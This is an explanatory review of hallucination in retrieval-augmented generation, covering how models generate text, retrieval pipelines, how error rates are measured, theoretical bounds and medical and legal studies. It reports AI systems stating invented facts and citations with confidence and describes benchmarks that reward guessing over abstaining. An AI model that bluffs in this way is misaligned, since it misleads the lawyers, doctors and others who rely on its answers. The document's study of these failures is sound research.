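# Hallucination rates in retrieval-augmented generation: why AI outputs are claims to be checked, and how error rates vary across specialised domains

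## What retrieval-augmented generation is and what a hallucination rate counts

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way to answer questions with a language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A search step first finds documents that appear relevant to the question, and the model then writes its answer with those documents in its input. Without retrieval, a model can draw only on what it learned from its training text, which stops at a certain date and leaves out private material such as patient records and company files. RAG supplies the missing material and gives the reader a source to look up.

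Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they present as true a statement that is false or that their source does not support. RAG makes hallucinations less frequent but does not eliminate them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested AI research tools for lawyers and found fewer hallucinations than in a chatbot without retrieval, but still a substantial number. Hallucinations persist partly because of how a model writes and partly because of how it receives the documents.

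### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" becomes 0.77. A long answer takes hundreds of these rounds.

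A model answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", the token "Charles" is highly probable because the training text contains many questions followed by answers and a great deal about Darwin, so the model gives the right answer as the likely continuation. For an obscure book, the training text may contain little or nothing, but the model still produces a distribution, which will yield some plausible name.

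Jurafsky and Martin break text generation into eight steps. The software assembles the prompt, cuts it into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, runs these through the network, obtains a probability distribution over possible next tokens, chooses one, appends it and repeats, and stops when the model generates an end marker. None of these steps compares the text with a record of facts. A setting called temperature controls how readily the software picks a token other than the most probable one, so the same question can produce different answers.

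After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding answers that people or other models prefer, and then answers that a program can confirm as correct, mostly in areas such as mathematics and logic. This makes true statements more likely, but it does not add a check as the model writes, and the training data contain errors. In one example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the preferred answer to a question about ketchup includes the claim that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing also reward a plausible guess over abstention, where a system declines to answer or admits that it does not know.

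Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some can run a search or a calculation as they do so. Both can catch mistakes, but the model still relies on next-token prediction to decide whether to look something up and to report the result.

### The RAG pipeline, step by step

Researchers call a model "closed-book" if it answers from training alone, and RAG is open-book. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate RAG with the question "What year was the premiere of The Magic Flute?", whose correct answer is 1791.

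Before anyone asks a question, the developer splits the documents into passages, for example blocks of 100 tokens. Usually only a fraction of a long document is relevant to any one question, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains, and the rest would interfere with answering it. Splitting by length is simple, but *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) notes that it can cut a sentence in two. In legal documents it can also separate a provision from the text it refers to, so the model may receive a rule without its exception. *StrucChunk* (2026) proposes splitting along clause boundaries for this reason.

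When a question comes in, the system has to find matching passages. The classic technique is keyword search, often with a formula called BM25. For each word in the question, BM25 computes the following value for a passage, and the passage's score is the sum:

log(N / df) × tf / (k × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg) + tf)

N is the number of passages in the collection, df is the number that contain the word, and tf measures how often the word occurs in the passage. L is the length of the passage and Lavg is the average length. The settings k and b control how much repetition and length, respectively, affect the score. The first factor gives rare words more weight. For example, only one of Shakespeare's 37 plays contains "Romeo", so the word is a strong clue to the right play. The word "good" occurs in all 37 and adds nothing to the score. BM25 fails when the question and the document use different words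 for the same thing. A search for "heart attack" will miss a passage that mentions only "myocardial infarction".

Embedding search was developed to deal with this problem.

An encoder, a small language model, converts the question and each passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The system multiplies the question's list by each passage's list, entry by entry, and adds up the results; a higher total means a closer match. But a close match can still be the wrong document. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) reports that search systems frequently select passages from the wrong contract because contracts share so much of their wording. In law, relevance also depends on the court and the date, as Magesh and colleagues point out, and neither may be clear from the passage's wording.

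The system ranks the passages and keeps the top few. Some systems first use a fast method such as BM25 to pick a shortlist, then reorder it with a slower, more accurate model that processes the question and each passage together. Reordering cannot recover a passage that the first step left out.

Next, the software builds the prompt by joining the retrieved passages and adding an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question". Including too few passages may leave out the one that matters, while including too many can make the model overlook it. Models tend to miss relevant text in the middle of a long input, according to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) found that answer quality fell once the retrieved text exceeded about 2,500 tokens. That experiment used a small model,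 and there is no reason to expect the same threshold in larger ones.

The model then generates the answer token by token, as before, except that each token's probability now also depends on the retrieved passages. The probability of an answer with tokens x1 to xn is the product of the terms p(xi | R(q), q, x<i), where q is the question, R(q) the retrieved passages and x<i the tokens already written. The passages make a supported answer more likely, but the model can still depart from them. Magesh and colleagues describe how, in law, the search can find the special rule that applies and the model can still produce the general rule, because its training text contained far more about the general rule.

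Finally, many systems attach citations to their answers, most simply by asking the model for them in the prompt. The model then generates the citations as it does the rest of the answer, and they can point to passages that do not support the sentences they follow.

This basic pipeline searches only once. *SoK*, a review of the field (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), calls the design brittle because the model cannot search again if the first search returns poor material. In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides when to search and can search again with a different query. This can make up for a poor first search, but it also creates longer chains of steps, in which an early error can affect every later step.

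### Correctness and groundedness

An answer from a RAG system can fail on correctness, which is whether its statements are true, or on groundedness, also called faithfulness, which is whether the documents supplied or cited support them. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls the first failure a "factuality hallucination" and the second a "faithfulness hallucination". An answer to the Magic Flute question can fail on either one, both or neither.

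| Answer | Content of the retrieved passage | Correct? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1791 | States that the premiere took place in 1791 | Yes | Yes |
| 1791 | Summarises the plot, gives no date | Yes | No |
| 1781 | Misprints the year of the premiere as 1781 | No | Yes |
| 1789 | Summarises the plot, gives no date | No | No |

If the passage contains only a plot summary, the year 1791 came from the model's training, and a reader who opens the source cannot confirm it. In the case of the misprint, the answer matches its source, so checking it against the source won't reveal the error.

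Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recounts how Google's AI Overview, which shows generated summaries in search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Magesh and colleagues describe a legal error that is harder to spot. A research tool gave the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law and linked to a real case that had not been overturned. But that case described the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

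A statement with a citation can also be misgrounded, meaning that the cited source is real but does not support it. For instance, an answer might correctly say that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 case on police questioning, instead of *Obergefell v. Hodges*. Such errors take more work to find than invented cases, because the reader has to open the source and understand it rather than just look up whether it exists.

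"Grounded" has two meanings in the literature. Computer scientists usually mean that an answer keeps to the documents supplied, whatever their quality. Magesh and colleagues require the documents to be the law that governs the question. If the search returns a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the answer cites it accurately, a computer scientist may call the answer grounded while a lawyer may call it misgrounded.

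Some errors start with a false-premise question, in which the user assumes something untrue that a good answer must correct. One example in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) asks how the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR contains no such requirement, yet many of the systems in the study accepted the premise and built on it. Retrieval may offer little protection, because a search will find passages about assessments and safeguards, but the law has no passage listing the duties it does not impose. Magesh and colleagues asked a legal research tool about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it returned a real case by a different judge.

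### What goes into a hallucination rate

A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated items divided by the number of items examined. Researchers often break answers into claims, which are single statements that can each be checked on their own. The claim-level rate is the share of all claims that are hallucinated, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucinated claim. If an answer makes four claims and one is hallucinated, it counts as one hallucinated claim out of four in the claim-level rate, and as one hallucinated answer in the answer-level rate.

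Every hallucination rate depends on several choices, the first of which is what to count. A claim is contradicted if the reference text shows it to be false, and unsupported if the text neither supports nor contradicts it. For example, an answer that dates a premiere to 1789 is contradicted if the text gives 1791 and unsupported if the text gives no date. Das and colleagues count both kinds in their main rates and publish separate "strict" rates for contradicted claims alone. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose that an output hallucinates only if at least one of its claims is false, and they mark claims that nobody can settle as unknown. Researchers must also decide how to divide an answer into claims. Liu and colleagues warn that this step should not turn "X is likely true" into "X is true".

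A hallucination rate also depends on its denominator, which can be all claims, all answers, or only the answers in which the system did not abstain. It depends too on which questions the researchers asked, particularly how many had false premises.

A hallucination rate also depends on the reference, the standard against which the grader compares each claim. This may be the retrieved passages, the cited source, an expert's model answer or the best available evidence about the world. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character without a real address. That answer is true, but it counts as a hallucination if the reference is the passage. They recommend that every study specify its reference, what information the model had access to,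 and which source takes priority when two conflict.

The last choice is the grader. Experts can assess difficult material, but their time is expensive, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Jurafsky and Martin note that the judge's instructions need careful writing and that researchers often compare its grades with those of human experts on a small sample. This comparison is especially important in specialised fields. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), by the Luxembourg team behind the GDPR example, reports that existing automatic methods for claim-level grading work well on general topics but have important limitations in law, above all in detecting contradictions.

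### Three outputs to check

The following outputs are invented, but their form is typical of what a professional might receive.

A lawyer asks about a commercial lease and gets the answer "The tenant may end the lease on 60 days' written notice (Lease, clause 14.2)." To check the answer's groundedness, the lawyer would have to confirm that clause 14.2 comes from this lease and not a near-identical one, that it specifies 60 days, and that it gives the right to the tenant and not the landlord. A grounded answer could still be wrong, because another clause may rule out notice in the first three years, a later amendment may have changed the notice period, or local law may override the clause.

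A doctor receives this answer: "Adults with reduced kidney function should take half the usual dose, 250 mg twice a day (Hospital guideline, page 12)." The doctor needs to check that page 12 covers this drug and applies to adults, and find the guideline's threshold for reduced kidney function. The doctor also needs to check that the usual dose is 500 mg twice a day, since 250 mg would not otherwise be half, and whether a newer edition exists. If the question assumed reduced kidney function but the patient's latest blood test is normal, the answer may follow the guideline exactly and still be wrong for this patient.

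An analyst might be given the output "Revenue rose 12% to $840 million in the third quarter on strong demand in Asia (Quarterly report, page 4)." This sentence makes three claims. The analyst can look up the $840 million on page 4 and check that the currency and period are right. Checking the 12% requires an earlier figure, possibly from another document. Growth is 12% if revenue was $750 million before, but only 5% if it was $800 million. The analyst also needs to know whether the comparison is with the previous quarter or the same quarter a year earlier. To check the claim about demand in Asia, the analyst has to find where the company gives that explanation. If page 4 contains only a table of this quarter's figures, the citation supports only the $840 million.

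## Why a model's output is a claim and not a fact: the theoretical case

The lawyer, the doctor and the analyst in those examples each received a fluent, specific sentence and had to compare it with something outside the answer. This was necessary because a language model generates text that is likely given its training and its input, and likely text can be false. A false sentence can read as well as a true one, so a reader who has only the output cannot tell which it is, and the output remains a claim until someone checks it.

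Most of a model's outputs may be true, but even if it is right 99 times out of 100, the one wrong answer looks like the right ones.

### Likely text and true text

Language models generate likely text almost by definition. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) treats a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Later training changes the probabilities, but the model still generates its text from them.

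Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference between likelihood and truth with a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews praised it. People often write sentences like this, so a good predictor gives them a reasonable probability. But if a model makes one up, the sentence is almost certainly false, because the possible combinations of person, dish, place and day vastly outnumber the lunches people actually ate.

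Errors in the training text make hallucination worse, but a model can hallucinate without them, because its training text is finite and some facts follow no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the Nature version of their preprint, that a perfect predictor with unlimited error-free training text would generate no falsehoods. Real models also do well where text is regular or repetitive, so they rarely misspell words or get a country's capital wrong.

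The same article shows how well a false sentence can read. In November 2025 the team asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it said trades on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Someone who sees all three answers will become suspicious, but comparing them is already a check that a single output doesn't provide.

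Readers can sometimes detect an error from the text alone. If an answer contradicts itself, at least one of its claims must be false, though readers usually cannot tell which. An expert may also spot an error at once, but does so using knowledge from outside the output.

Software can detect signs of error that people miss, but it also depends on outside evidence. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, in an abstract model of the task, that a detector typically cannot succeed if its training examples are all true statements. Detection becomes possible when the examples also include false statements labelled as false. The detector in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) uses a model's internal activity and was trained on labels from an LLM judge, which compared answers with reference evidence.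 Such a detector can estimate how likely a new claim is to be false, but the estimate depends on earlier checks of other claims.

### Human error, fixed outputs and stated confidence

Human experts also err, and a colleague's memo is also a set of claims. The argument applies to any source whose words do not show whether they are true. But people and models learn to express doubt in different ways. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues note that students also bluff in exams, but that people learn outside school the value of admitting uncertainty, whereas developers evaluate models mainly with exam-like tests. Readers are also used to taking precise detail as a sign that the writer looked something up, which is less reliable with a model because it can generate an invented page number as easily as a real one.

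A model can still give false answers after a developer removes the randomness from its output. With "greedy" decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer, even if that answer is false.

Making a model give the same answer every time can hide a sign that it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the correct date is in the autumn. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that incompatible answers to a repeated question suggest that a model lacks the knowledge to answer it. With greedy decoding, the user would see only one date.

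A more serious objection is that a system could state how likely each of its claims is to be true. This would require calibration, which means that the stated probabilities match how often the claims are true. If a calibrated system gives each of 200 claims a 90% probability of being true, about 20 of them will be false. These probabilities help a reader decide how much checking to do and where to start, but they do not show which claims are false.

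A calibrated model can also have any error rate. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that hallucinates every time but is perfectly calibrated, because it always states 0% confidence. To find out whether a system is calibrated, someone has to check its answers and compare the results with its stated confidence.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

Under certain assumptions, a model that is well calibrated after its initial training must hallucinate at a rate that one can estimate from the training text.

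Kalai and Vempala's proof deals with arbitrary facts, such as who ate what and where, which nobody can work out from other facts. It assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the model generates statements without a prompt. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement of this kind. The proof defines calibration over statements rather than tokens. A model is calibrated if each group of statements to which it assigns equal probability occurs in its output about as often as in real text.

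The proof uses a method dating back to Alan Turing for estimating how much of a source a sample has missed. The share of items in the sample that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 200 of 1,000 statements appear once, about 20% of further statements from the same source will be new. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements outside its training text. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

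With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets, Kalai and Vempala's bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F / H − 7 / √n

M is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible false statements, and n is the number of training documents. Suppose that half the facts appear once, that there are a million documents, and that false statements outnumber true ones so heavily that the third term is negligible. A perfectly calibrated model then hallucinates in at least 0.5 − 0.007, or 49.3%, of the statements it generates. With a miscalibration of 0.2, the minimum falls to 29.3%.

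Kalai and colleagues extend this to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". They start from a simpler task, that of classifying statements as valid or as errors. The test for this task consists half of statements from error-free training text and half of errors picked at random. Any language model can take it. One calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid statements, then:

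generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − V / E − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration at the 1/E threshold. The factor of 2 arises as follows. A false statement above the threshold makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/E, so it counts at least twice as much in generation as in the test. The model gives a true statement below the threshold too little probability. If the model is calibrated, it gives all below-threshold statements together about as much probability as they have in real text, so the probability missing from the true ones goes to false ones.

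A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V / E in the version of the formula for questions is about 0.005. A calibrated model that misclassifies 10% of the test items must therefore give false answers at least 19.5% of the time. If a birthday never appears in the training text, the model can only guess whether a given date is correct. But spelling follows rules that a model can learn, so its rates of misclassification and false answers are both low.

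The team uses this to derive a new lower bound on errors, based on facts seen once. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after initial training. The full formula subtracts 2 / 364, the model's miscalibration and (35 + 6 ln N) / √N, where N is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration, the minimum is about 19% for a billion examples but only about 8% for a million, so the 20% figure is a good approximation only for a large training set. The team also proves that some calibrated model has an error rate of no more than about 20%, so the bound could hardly be higher.

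Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by training simple models on text whose facts they controlled. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once. They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate.

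The bound does not explain why models invent references, a kind of hallucination that matters a great deal to professionals. Authors, publishers and databases repeat the details of a publication in many places, so few references should appear only once. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need for models to invent them. Yet invented references are common, and Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers whom a court fined $5,000 for submitting made-up cases. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store titles than a database.

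Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, give a possible reason for hallucination. They assume that a model has seen every fact it will need, was ideally trained, may treat everything else as false, and is limited only by its memory. They show that if facts are rare among plausible statements, the model uses its memory most efficiently by giving high confidence to all the facts and some falsehoods. A model that never rejects a fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of falsehoods needs at least log2(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. That is about 6.6 bits if it accepts 1% of falsehoods and about 10 if it accepts 0.1%. Each further halving of the share takes another bit per fact, and no finite memory reduces it to zero. A model could reject more falsehoods with the same memory, but only by also rejecting more facts.

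### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

These bounds apply to base models, which have had only the initial training on text. Developers use later training partly to reduce hallucination, but it can also make models less well calibrated. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after later training largely because of how developers grade models.

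Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Any system that takes such a test will therefore score higher on average by guessing whenever p is above zero, even if it picks a birthday at random and p is 1/365.

The team found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks it examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, rates answers on a scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still be rated lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, so a preference for guessing can spread well beyond the test.

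Results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much the grading can leave out. The last column, calculated from the others, subtracts one point for each error.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed that errors carried no penalty and that they should always guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%.

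Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. To encourage a model to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, the test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstention and −t/(1 − t) for an error. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The table below gives the penalty for three thresholds and the average score for answering at different levels of confidence.

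| Threshold t | Penalty t/(1 − t) | Score at 60% | Score at 80% | Score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer at the first two thresholds and abstain at 0.9. The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for the 0.75 threshold as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests whether open models follow such rules, uses the correct value of 3.

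The scheme assumes that every response is correct, wrong or an abstention, and that all errors on a question are equally bad. But according to the Nature article, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Users also rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be.

### How models choose between answering and abstaining

A penalty for wrong answers can help only if the model's decision to answer depends on how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, states that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model has an accurate estimate of its chances of being right.

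Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models in February 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In nearly every case the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The team also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. It reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, for example from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, because some of the discarded answers were correct. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the instructions stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

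There is evidence that models carry usable information about their own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) relates a model's abstentions to its confidence and to the difficulty of the question. It also tests rival explanations, such as a learned habit of abstaining on certain topics, and concludes that models use their confidence to drive their behavior.

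Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, investigated why this information often fails to prevent a wrong answer. They tested ten models on questions with and without answers. Just before each response began, they compared the model's highest score for a token that would start an answer with its highest score for one that would start an abstention, such as "Unsure". In 97.6% of cases, the model went on to write the type of response with the higher score.

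On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41%. Random sampling was not the cause, because all of the models used greedy decoding. Yet the gap between the two scores was a good indicator of whether a question had an answer. When an answerable question was compared with an unanswerable one, the gap was larger for the answerable question about 81% of the time.

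The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of the components they examined. Components that favour answering act in the earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to outweigh them. A small program that used the activity of these components to decide was right 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the model's own scores. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the improvement also appeared in models of up to 35 billion. The leading commercial systems may behave differently.

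This supports the view that part of the problem is how models act on uncertainty, and that better training can reduce it. The output still has to be checked against an outside source, because even the improved decision was sometimes wrong, and the researchers needed questions with known answers to find that out.

### What "inevitable" requires

Some researchers conclude that no amount of progress will eliminate hallucination. For example, Das and Srivastava (2026) ask in *Innovation* whether a model could avoid Kalai and Vempala's bound by giving up calibration. They say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training text, and they conclude that a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates too.

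Suppose at most K statements are true and U plausible statements don't appear in the training text. If all the unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each is true with probability at most K/U. A model innovates if it gives some probability to at least one unseen statement, and that statement is false with probability at least 1 − K/U. With a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, the chance that such a model never hallucinates is at most one in a million.

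Das and Srivastava also give a lower bound on the hallucination rate. If K/U is 1 in 1,000, then with 95% probability at least 98% of the model's new output is false. A model that produces new statements 30% of the time would then hallucinate at least 29.4% of the time. More training text would not help if the model kept producing new statements at the same rate.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can correctly add two numbers it has never seen together. The framework also counts a statement as true only if it belongs to the source of the training text, so a correct inference missing from that source would count as a hallucination. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework has no notion of truth based on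 meaning, and that feedback on outputs might reduce hallucination while innovation continues. In their experiment, which trained very simple models on 2,350 customer reviews, the hallucination and innovation rates tracked each other closely, but the graders judged only whether a generated text could be a review.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) takes a different argument from the theory of computation. It numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the output of the model with the same number. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. This is valid, but it requires a "truth" constructed to disagree with each model, and it counts "I don't know" as an error. The paper also uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program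 will ever stop. No algorithm can solve it for all programs, so a model that must always answer yes or no will make infinitely many mistakes.

The two camps disagree about whether a system must always answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. In its summary of their work, OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, on the grounds that "language models can abstain when uncertain". Mohsin and colleagues reply, in effect, that abstention leaves the system incomplete. Both are right about the mathematics, since a system can avoid hallucination by declining enough questions but cannot answer everything and always be correct. A practical system lies somewhere in between, so its hallucination rate has to be measured.

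### What changes when the system retrieves documents

Retrieval mainly weakens the premise that likelihood and truth can diverge. A clause in a lease or a patient's latest test result may appear once in the training text or not at all, and the error bounds for base models are worst for facts this rare. If the search puts the right document into the input, the model no longer has to guess the fact, and the true answer becomes a likely continuation. Retrieval also removes the bottleneck in Guo and Li's theory, since the model does not need to store facts it can look up.

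Kalai and Vempala say there is no clear statistical reason why a model must hallucinate about a document it has been given. If comparing the output with the document reveals such errors, a filter can remove them. Kalai and Vempala add that models still invent details that are not in the source, even when told to use nothing else. Such a filter would check only whether the document supports the output, not whether the output is correct.

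With retrieval, the model still generates its answer by probability, and an unsupported sentence still reads as well as a supported one, perhaps now with a citation after it. The reader does gain a document to compare the sentence with. But retrieval cannot fix every error. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to models processing tokens rather than letters, and looking up documents may not help with that.

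When the search fails, a model has as much incentive to guess as it would without retrieval. On a test of 100 questions, a RAG system might find the right passage for 80 and answer all of those correctly. For the other 20 it finds nothing useful, and a guess would be right one time in ten. If it guesses, it gets 82 right and hallucinates 18 times. If it abstains, it gets 80 right and never hallucinates. Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing scores two points higher. If each error instead carries a penalty of 3 points, guessing scores 28 and abstaining scores 80.

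Nguyen and colleagues' experiment included questions that could not be answered from the supplied text. One question set pairs questions with passages that do not contain the answer, and another removes a document that the answer depends on. On both sets, all ten models leaned towards answering a substantial share of these questions.

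## Experiments that change what is retrieved

To isolate the effect of retrieval, researchers can give the same model the same questions several times and change only the documents. Any difference in the answers then comes from the documents or from randomness in the model's output. Outsiders can seldom do this with commercial legal research tools because the vendor controls the search, so researchers mostly experiment on systems they build themselves. They have found that changing the documents can greatly raise or lower the error rate.

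### Curated sources, web search and no retrieval

Japan's National Cancer Center runs a website called the Cancer Information Service, whose content medical professionals write and review. In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, each with this website, with Google search results, and with no documents. The six chatbots answered the same 62 questions in Japanese in 2024. The website covers 31 of the questions, and the other 31 are about topics that it does not cover but that people raise on a public question-and-answer forum.

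One of the researchers, who had eight years' experience at a university hospital, graded the answers and consulted a senior cancer physician about unclear cases. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained invented names, incorrect information or confident statements without evidence, or if it risked medical harm. The last column below is calculated from the study's counts.

| Source and model | Questions answered | Answers with a hallucination | Share of all 62 questions | Share of answers given |
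|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer website, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Cancer website, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 3% | 7% |
| Google, GPT-4 | 30 | 8 | 13% | 27% |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 | 23% | 28% |
| No documents, GPT-4 | 62 | 23 | 37% | 37% |
| No documents, GPT-3.5 | 62 | 25 | 40% | 40% |

Curated documents clearly helped, partly by making the chatbots abstain. Both website chatbots declined all 31 questions that the site does not cover. But the GPT-4 version also declined nine that the site does cover, so it lost some useful answers in achieving its perfect record.

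Web search helped much less. On the 31 questions outside the website's scope, the Google chatbot hallucinated in 6 of its 16 answers with GPT-4 and in 11 of 22 with GPT-3.5. Without retrieval, GPT-4 hallucinated on 11 of the 31 questions and GPT-3.5 on 10. So when the chatbots with web search did answer, their answers were no more reliable than those given without retrieval, though the numbers are small. Nishisako and colleagues suspect that the search returned misleading pages, but they did not check them, so some of these errors may have come from the models.

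### When similar X-rays supply the wrong findings

Retrieval can also add errors that the model would not have made alone. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) had the model LLaVA-1.5 write reports on 100 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a hospital dataset. The model wrote each report three times, once from the image alone, once with the reports of the three most similar X-rays in a pool of 400, and once with three reports chosen because they described different conditions.

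The researchers used software that detects 14 conditions to compare each generated report with the original hospital report. They calculated an F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of reported findings that are right and R is the share of true findings that the model reported. They also measured "retrieval-induced hallucination", where a finding appears in the model's report and in a retrieved report but not in the original.

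| Retrieved reports | F1 | Reports with any unsupported finding | Reports with an unsupported finding that also appears in a retrieved report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 32% | 0% |
| From similar X-rays | 0.402 | 80% | 76% |
| Deliberately mismatched | 0.043 | 98% | 98% |

When the model was also given reports from similar X-rays, its F1 score doubled, but the share of its reports with an unsupported finding rose from 32% to 80%. F1 could still rise because the model had missed most findings when it had only the image, and retrieval helped it name more of the conditions that were present as well as more that were not. A developer who looked only at F1 would have missed the increase in unsupported findings.

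Three full reports mention many conditions, so a model could match one of them by chance. To estimate how often this happens, Idoko and colleagues compared the reports the model wrote from the image alone with the retrieved reports it had not received. These matched in 18% of cases, far below 76% and 98%. The model also copied text. With similar X-rays, 95% of its reports contained at least eight consecutive words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the original. Some of these passages described another patient's catheter, goitre or missing breast.

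Similarity scores did not predict retrieval-induced hallucination. When the researchers divided the X-rays into four groups by best-match score, the rates of these hallucinations, from the lowest-scoring group to the highest, were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%. The encoder represents nearly all chest X-rays similarly, with best-match scores between 0.860 and 0.979. The scores depend mostly on anatomy and how the image was taken, and little on disease. For 24 of the 28 X-rays without any of the conditions, the search returned at least one report of an abnormal X-ray.

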